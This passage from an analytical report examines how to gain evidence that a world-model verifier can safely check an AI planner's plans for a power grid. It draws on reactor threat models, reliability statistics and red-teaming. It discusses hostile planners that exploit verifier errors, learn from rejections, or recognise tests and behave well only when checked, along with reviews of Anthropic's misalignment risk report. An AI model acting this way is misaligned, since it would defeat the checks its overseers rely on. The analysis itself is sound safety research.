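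Schneider therefore advises designers to decide which threats they face before they design any defences. He thinks they can then concentrate on flaws that their chosen opponents could exploit, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro's argument would require them to remove every flaw. He warns, however, that a flaw nobody can exploit now may become exploitable later. Like Yudkowsky, he favours designs that depend on weaker assumptions, but he warns that such algorithms are often slower and more complicated, and that some functions are impossible without certain assumptions.

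A world model's maximum error therefore has to be small only over the plans that the specified planner could find. If the planner improves, the operator has to check the model over a larger set of plans, even if the model and the grid haven't changed.

### One method for accidents and attacks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and William Young argued in 2014 that engineers should analyse accidents and attacks together. Their method, described in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory*, starts with the losses that a system must avoid. Analysts list the dangerous conditions that could lead to those losses, map who or what controls each part of the system, find the commands that would be dangerous, and then ask why a controller might issue them.

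Controllers often cause harm because they have a wrong picture of the system's state. Leveson and Young give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The centrifuges could not safely spin above a maximum speed. If a controller registers a speed lower than the real one, it might order them to speed up until they break, whether the false reading came from a faulty sensor or an attacker. Leveson and Young think defenders should concentrate on preventing such conditions rather than on predicting attackers, because defenders can control the conditions but not the attackers.

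The method suits plan checking well because an error in a world model is a wrong picture of the system. On the grid, disconnecting a certain line while the voltage is high could cause an overload. The verifier might approve that command because a voltmeter has failed, because its world model has no variable for voltage, or because a hostile planner has exploited that omission. Automatically blocking the command whenever a reliable meter shows high voltage would prevent the overload in all three cases, without the engineers having to estimate how likely each one was. If an attacker could forge that meter's readings, the engineers would also need a second, separately protected meter.

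But the method has no rule for when engineers should stop. In a serious analysis they will find hundreds of dangerous scenarios, and an operator who can prevent only some of them still needs failure rates for the accidental ones and a threat model for the deliberate ones.

Measures against accidents and attacks can also conflict. Schneider points out that extra copies of a system protect against breakdowns but give a spy more places to steal secrets. Similarly, detailed explanations of why a plan was rejected help hostile planners as well as honest engineers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to keep a requirement that reactor owners check whether changes to safety measures could harm security, and whether changes to security measures could harm safety. Operators of a plan checker would need a similar rule, whether or not they used the same method to analyze accidents and attacks.

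### What carries over to a planner

The design basis threat is probably the most useful idea to borrow. An operator could specify the planner that the check has to withstand, including how many plans the planner can choose from, what information it has about the verifier's model and how much information it gets from rejections. The earlier bound for 1,024 random candidates already assumes such a planner, with full information about the model's errors but only one plan to submit.

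The operator of a plan checker has more control over the threat than the owner of a reactor does. Guards can't limit how many attackers arrive or what weapons they bring, so a reactor's design basis threat is a guess about the attackers. The operator can enforce many of the assumptions about the planner by fixing the list of candidate plans, withholding explanations and limiting the number of attempts, although the planner's knowledge and goals are much harder to control.

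Attacks may also shift to another error when the operator corrects one, but how much this matters depends on the planner. Suppose the world model underestimates the heating of two lines. One candidate plan in a million is a false accept because of the first line, and another one in a million because of the second. Plans that exploit the first error score on average three standard deviations higher than good plans, while those that exploit the second score only one higher. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of a million candidates then has about a 9 per cent chance of choosing a bad plan, nearly always because of the first line. Correcting the first error reduces the chance to about 0.05 per cent, because the second raises scores much less.

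A hostile planner that can recognise false accepts would switch to the second error, so the correction lowers its chance of finding at least one bad plan among a million candidates only from 86 to 63 per cent. This reduces the risk from a hostile planner by about a quarter, whereas the same correction reduces the risk from an ambitious planner by more than 99 per cent. An operator who assumed the wrong kind of planner would badly misjudge the value of correcting errors one at a time.

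Other features of the older fields carry over less well. Terrorists who fail usually die or go to prison, which limits how often they try and deters others. A rejected plan has no consequence for the planner unless the operator shuts planners down for repeated failures, and honest planners will also have many plans rejected. Schneider notes that an attack can be hard to devise but easy to repeat once someone has packaged it. If a hundred grids used the same planner and world model, and one copy of the planner learned to exploit an error, all the others might be able to exploit it after the next update. A safety engineer couldn't then treat the grids as independent trials.

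Threat specifications for planners would also go out of date quickly. The rule containing the design basis threat for reactors dates from 1979, and regulators revised it substantially in 2007, after the September 2001 attacks. Human attackers gain new skills and weapons over years, while a developer can replace a planner with a much more capable one in a few months.

Planners checked by world models have almost no history of accidents or attacks. Aviation regulators could draw on millions of flight hours for their one-in-a-billion figure. The bioterrorism assessment had much less evidence behind it, but there were at least real terrorist groups to study, along with their aims and a few past attacks. An operator assessing the risk that a planner will deliberately exploit a verifier's model has some experiments on small control tasks, in which no planner was trying to deceive anyone, and analogies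 such as the attacks on Go programs. Experts could still estimate the probability that a planner is hostile, but they would have hardly any past cases to check their estimates against.

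## What counts as evidence that a model is safe to rely on

An operator with no past cases can still test the world model. Suppose the grid's engineers draw a million candidate plans at random from the planner's usual source, run the verifier on each, calculate how every accepted plan would actually affect the line loads, and find no false accepts. An engineer who takes the component-failure view will see good evidence of a low failure rate, while one who takes the vulnerability view will point out that nobody searched for a bad plan that the verifier would accept.

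### The rule of three

A million clean tests can't show that the rate is zero, since a model with a low enough rate would often pass too, but they do put a limit on it. If each candidate independently has a probability $p$ of being a false accept, $n$ candidates contain none with probability $(1-p)^n$. The engineers look for the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

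$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, after a million tests without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on a model's error rate is three in a million, because a model with any higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. A model with the error rate in the grid example, one in a million, would pass 37 per cent of the time.

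The bound depends on how much confidence the engineers want. It rises to $4.6/n$ for 99 per cent confidence, while a bound of $1/n$ gives only 63 per cent. After a million miles without a failure, engineers can therefore be about 63 per cent confident that the self-driving car described by Dalrymple and colleagues fails less than once per million miles.

One candidate in ten passes the check, so three false accepts per million candidates is three per 100,000 accepted plans. An operator who carries out one accepted plan an hour could then expect an overload at most about once every four years.

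All of this assumes that the tests are independent. If the engineers tested 1,000 plans against each of 1,000 days of demand data, the million tests would cover only 1,000 days of weather. For an error that appears only in certain weather and then affects every plan, the bound would be three in 1,000.

### Plans that a planner has searched for

The bound applies only to plans drawn the way the engineers drew them. A planner that searches a million new candidates and submits the one with the highest predicted power does not draw plans that way. If the true false-accept rate equals the bound, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of those candidates is a false accept.

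Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula that leads to a less pessimistic figure. They imagine an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

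When $t$ equals $t_0$, this is one half. If we count plans instead of hours, then after a million tests with no false accepts, there is still an even chance that the next million candidates include one.

The chance that the planner submits a bad plan also depends on how much model errors raise a plan's score, so neither figure measures it. The clean tests provide no information about this effect, because they contained no false accepts whose scores the engineers could compare. The tests are more useful if the operator restricts the search. If the planner must choose from 1,024 random candidates and the false-accept rate is at most three in a million, the chance that any candidate is a false accept is at most about 0.3 per cent, which also limits a hostile planner's chance of submitting one.

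For an unrestricted search, the engineers would do better to test the plans the planner chooses. They could run the search 3,000 times under different conditions and check only the winning plans. If none was a false accept, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the rate of false accepts among this planner's choices. Each run would take a million evaluations of the model but only one comparison with reality.

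That bound applies only to the planner as tested, so the engineers would have to repeat the runs if they retrained it or gave it more computing time. A planner that could tell a test from real use might also pass all 3,000 runs and submit a bad plan later. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this one of the hardest problems to rule out by testing, because such a planner behaves well when people are checking it.

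### How much testing very low rates require

Regulators of critical equipment often want failure rates far below one in 1,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system that may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system has a mean time to failure of ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

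Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli's figures are much less discouraging for slow systems. A system that handles one input an hour needs about ten billion tests for the same target. At a tenth of a second per test, one computer would take 31.7 years and a hundred would take about four months. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because engineers don't usually class them as real-time, but a verifier that approves one switching plan an hour is one of them. Its operator may be able to run enough tests to support a failure rate that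 aircraft makers could never support by testing.

The tests would have to use a simulation as their reference, because running even a million hourly plans on the real grid would take 114 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Engineers then have to worry more about the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each result was right. If the reference simulation, like the model being tested, has no variable for voltage, ten billion tests may all pass. If engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance of such a shared omission, running more of these tests can't reduce it.

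Good reasons for trusting a model before testing it can make up for a shortage of tests, but they have to be very strong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe the system meets the target before testing it. A good track record doesn't justify so much confidence. If a method has worked in all $n$ past projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it works in the next one is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten sound grid models, the eleventh would still have a one in twelve chance of being unsound.

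Correcting the model also weakens the existing evidence, because the old tests were run on a version that the operator no longer uses, and the correction may have introduced a new error. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident in a fix except by running the system for a long time without a failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that neither tests nor red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures, provides a "rigorous, quantifiable safety guarantee". This is too strong for plans from a known source, where the rule of three gives a quantified bound. The paper's own car example relies on the same reasoning. The conclusion does hold when an opponent chooses the plans, because testers who fail to find a bad plan have not shown that a better searcher would also fail.

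In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs and careful development are evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. This idea suits the vulnerability view better. If engineers are 99.9 per cent sure that a world model is sound, the chance that the verifier ever accepts a bad plan is at most one in 1,000, regardless of the planner's objective or information. This limit applies to all the plans together for as long as the grid stays the same. But in the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases, a hostile planner might cause one overload after another, whereas a failure rate of one in 1,000 per plan would space the overloads out.

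### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Security engineers start from a threat model, such as the attacker specified in the rules for nuclear reactors, and then have people attempt the attacks it describes. A grid operator might give a team the verifier's full code, a detailed simulation, a month of computing time and a bonus for every false accept they find. If they find none, the operator has evidence that a million random tests could not provide, though it is hard to quantify.

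Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring security by the attacker's effort. Time is a poor measure because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort includes money, skill, hours of work and practice on other systems. If $E$ is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function

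$$R(e)=P(E>e)$$

gives the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort $e$. An engineer might claim, for instance, that a model has a 90 per cent chance of withstanding a skilled team for 1,000 hours.

The main difficulty is that attackers learn from failed attempts. In random testing, the millionth test is as likely to fail as the first. Littlewood and colleagues contrast this with an attacker who guesses passwords and never repeats one. If there are two million possible passwords, her first guess has a one in two million chance of being right. After a million wrong guesses, the next has a one in a million chance, and she is certain to succeed within another million. So a long record of failed attacks can mean either that a system is strong or that an attacker is close to succeeding.

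Attackers can also invent new methods, so engineers can't list every possible attack and assign each a fixed probability, as they might with ordinary inputs.

The proposal was tentative and recommended starting with systems of modest security, because attackers would breach them often enough for researchers to collect data. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, followed it with two experiments on how to measure effort and reward. An operator could use the idea without knowing the whole function $R$. A report that a team with stated skills and access spent 1,000 hours and failed to breach the model is more informative than a report that the model passed red-teaming.

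Tests aimed at a model's weak points can give a very different picture of its accuracy from ordinary tests. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested two language models trained to predict what a computer terminal will display. On 700 scripts aimed at weak points, one model predicted the exact output 48 per cent of the time and the other 23 per cent. Earlier benchmarks measured average accuracy on typical interactions, whereas Imgrund and colleagues wanted to approximate the worst case. Their percentages are still averages rather than maximum errors, and many wrong predictions would do no harm. But an operator using one of these models to check commands would learn more from these percentages than from the model's accuracy on everyday commands.

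### How security evidence ages

The main evidence that many encryption schemes are secure is that skilled people keep trying to break them and failing. Mathematicians can't prove that nobody will find a fast way to do it. The strength of this evidence depends on who has tried, and in November 2026 a new kind of attacker produced results.

The US standards agency NIST has approved two schemes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, that are meant to resist quantum computers. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make the schemes efficient. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the AI company Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack that affects both schemes.

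CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the view of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of experts. The attack exploits algebraic patterns, and for some structured lattices the computation it needs grows with the size $n$ of each component roughly as $n^{\log n}$, far slower than exponential growth. With all constants set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 raises the computation from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$, while exponential growth of $2^n$ would raise it from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$.

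In the real attack, the constants are enormous. CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards, so the older attacks still take less computation, and even those are far from practical. Stronger versions of the standards also add components rather than increase $n$, so the slower growth doesn't directly apply to them. But CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future and does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

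The results did not make any system in use breakable, but they weakened the evidence that structured lattices are secure. Anthropic said that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it "remains confident" in its standards, and that it is "both prudent and urgent" for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI is quickly improving the tools for analysis.

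In the same research, Anthropic reported no better attacks on the mainstream schemes that use unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that those schemes are secure. A failed attempt by a stronger attacker updates the evidence, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Littlewood and colleagues would have needed a similar record.

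Evidence that a world model is safe to rely on would probably go out of date faster than evidence for lattice-based cryptography. Attackers improve in both cases, but a power grid also changes as people connect new generators and batteries, while the mathematics of a lattice stays the same. If a red team failed to find a false accept in 2026, that would be weak evidence about a 2027 planner, and weaker still if the grid had changed in the meantime.

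### Why ARIA accepts estimates as well as proofs

A proof still holds when attackers improve, but ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also accepts weaker evidence. Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, set out its aims in *Safeguarded AI: Constructing safety by design*. He warned that an evaluation that finds no problems gives very little confidence about inputs outside the test, and that red teams can't try everything. He preferred a probability bound that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family. Yet version 1.1 of his thesis widened the programme's scope to include estimates with only asymptotic guarantees, "if they incorporate adversarial training".

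An estimate with an asymptotic guarantee approaches the right answer as the computer does more work, but it may be wrong by an unknown amount when the computer stops. Dalrymple said such estimates were worth considering because nobody knew whether AI systems could find full proofs for complicated physical systems, so the programme explored both estimates and proofs.

The condition about adversarial training makes sense if a planner can search for errors in the estimates. Suppose a verifier judges each plan by simulating it 1,000 times. A plan with a 1 per cent chance of causing an overload will get through about four in 100,000 such checks without one. That hardly matters for a single plan, but if a planner submits a million such plans, about 43 will look safe. An adversary working for the verifier would search for runs that end in an overload instead of sampling runs at random. Developers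 could then retrain the estimator on the cases it had missed.

This adversary searches inside the world model. If the model has no variable for voltage, the adversary will never find a plan that fails because of voltage. Adversarial training can therefore make the verifier's calculations more reliable without making the world model more accurate. ARIA has since shifted its demonstrations towards cybersecurity, where this problem may be smaller because engineers can often run the real software and see whether an attack works.

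### Relying on what the planner cannot do

An operator may also have evidence that the planner is too weak to exploit the model's errors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this kind of evidence about the company's own AI models. Its argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how well safeguards would limit the harm.

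Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on the report.

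Limited ability is a legitimate reason to think a system is safe. If a grid planner can't tell false accepts from good plans, it can't deliberately submit false accepts, even if it is trying to cause an overload. But this evidence no longer holds once developers improve the planner, and it depends on measuring the planner's abilities correctly. Among the limitations of its argument, Anthropic lists the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that abilities change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise evaluations more often than it thinks.

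In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An operator who relies on a planner's limits would need a similar threshold, set low enough to leave time to strengthen the check.

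### What would refute a claim of safety

Suppose the engineers claim that one candidate in a million is a false accept, then test another million and find one false accept. On the component-failure view, this is no reason to withdraw the claim, because a model with that rate would produce at least one false accept in 63 per cent of such tests. Four or more would be a good reason, since a model with that rate would produce that many in less than 2 per cent of them.

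On the vulnerability view, a single false accept refutes the claim that a model is safe if the planner in the threat model could have found it. The engineers can correct the error, but they then need new evidence that the planner can't find another. If capable attackers with full access to the model keep failing as they spend more effort, someone who takes this view should find it less plausible that the planner will succeed.

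| | Component-failure view | Vulnerability view |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Clean tests on plans from the same source as in real use, with enough tests for the target rate | A proof backed by good evidence that the model is sound, or failed attacks by people or systems at least as capable as the planner, with their effort stated |
| Rejects | Tests on plans from another source, or an old rate applied to a new planner or a corrected model | Average accuracy, failed attacks by weaker opponents, or random tests when the planner's choice is unlimited |
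| Counts as refutation | More false accepts than the claimed rate would plausibly produce | One false accept that the specified planner could find |
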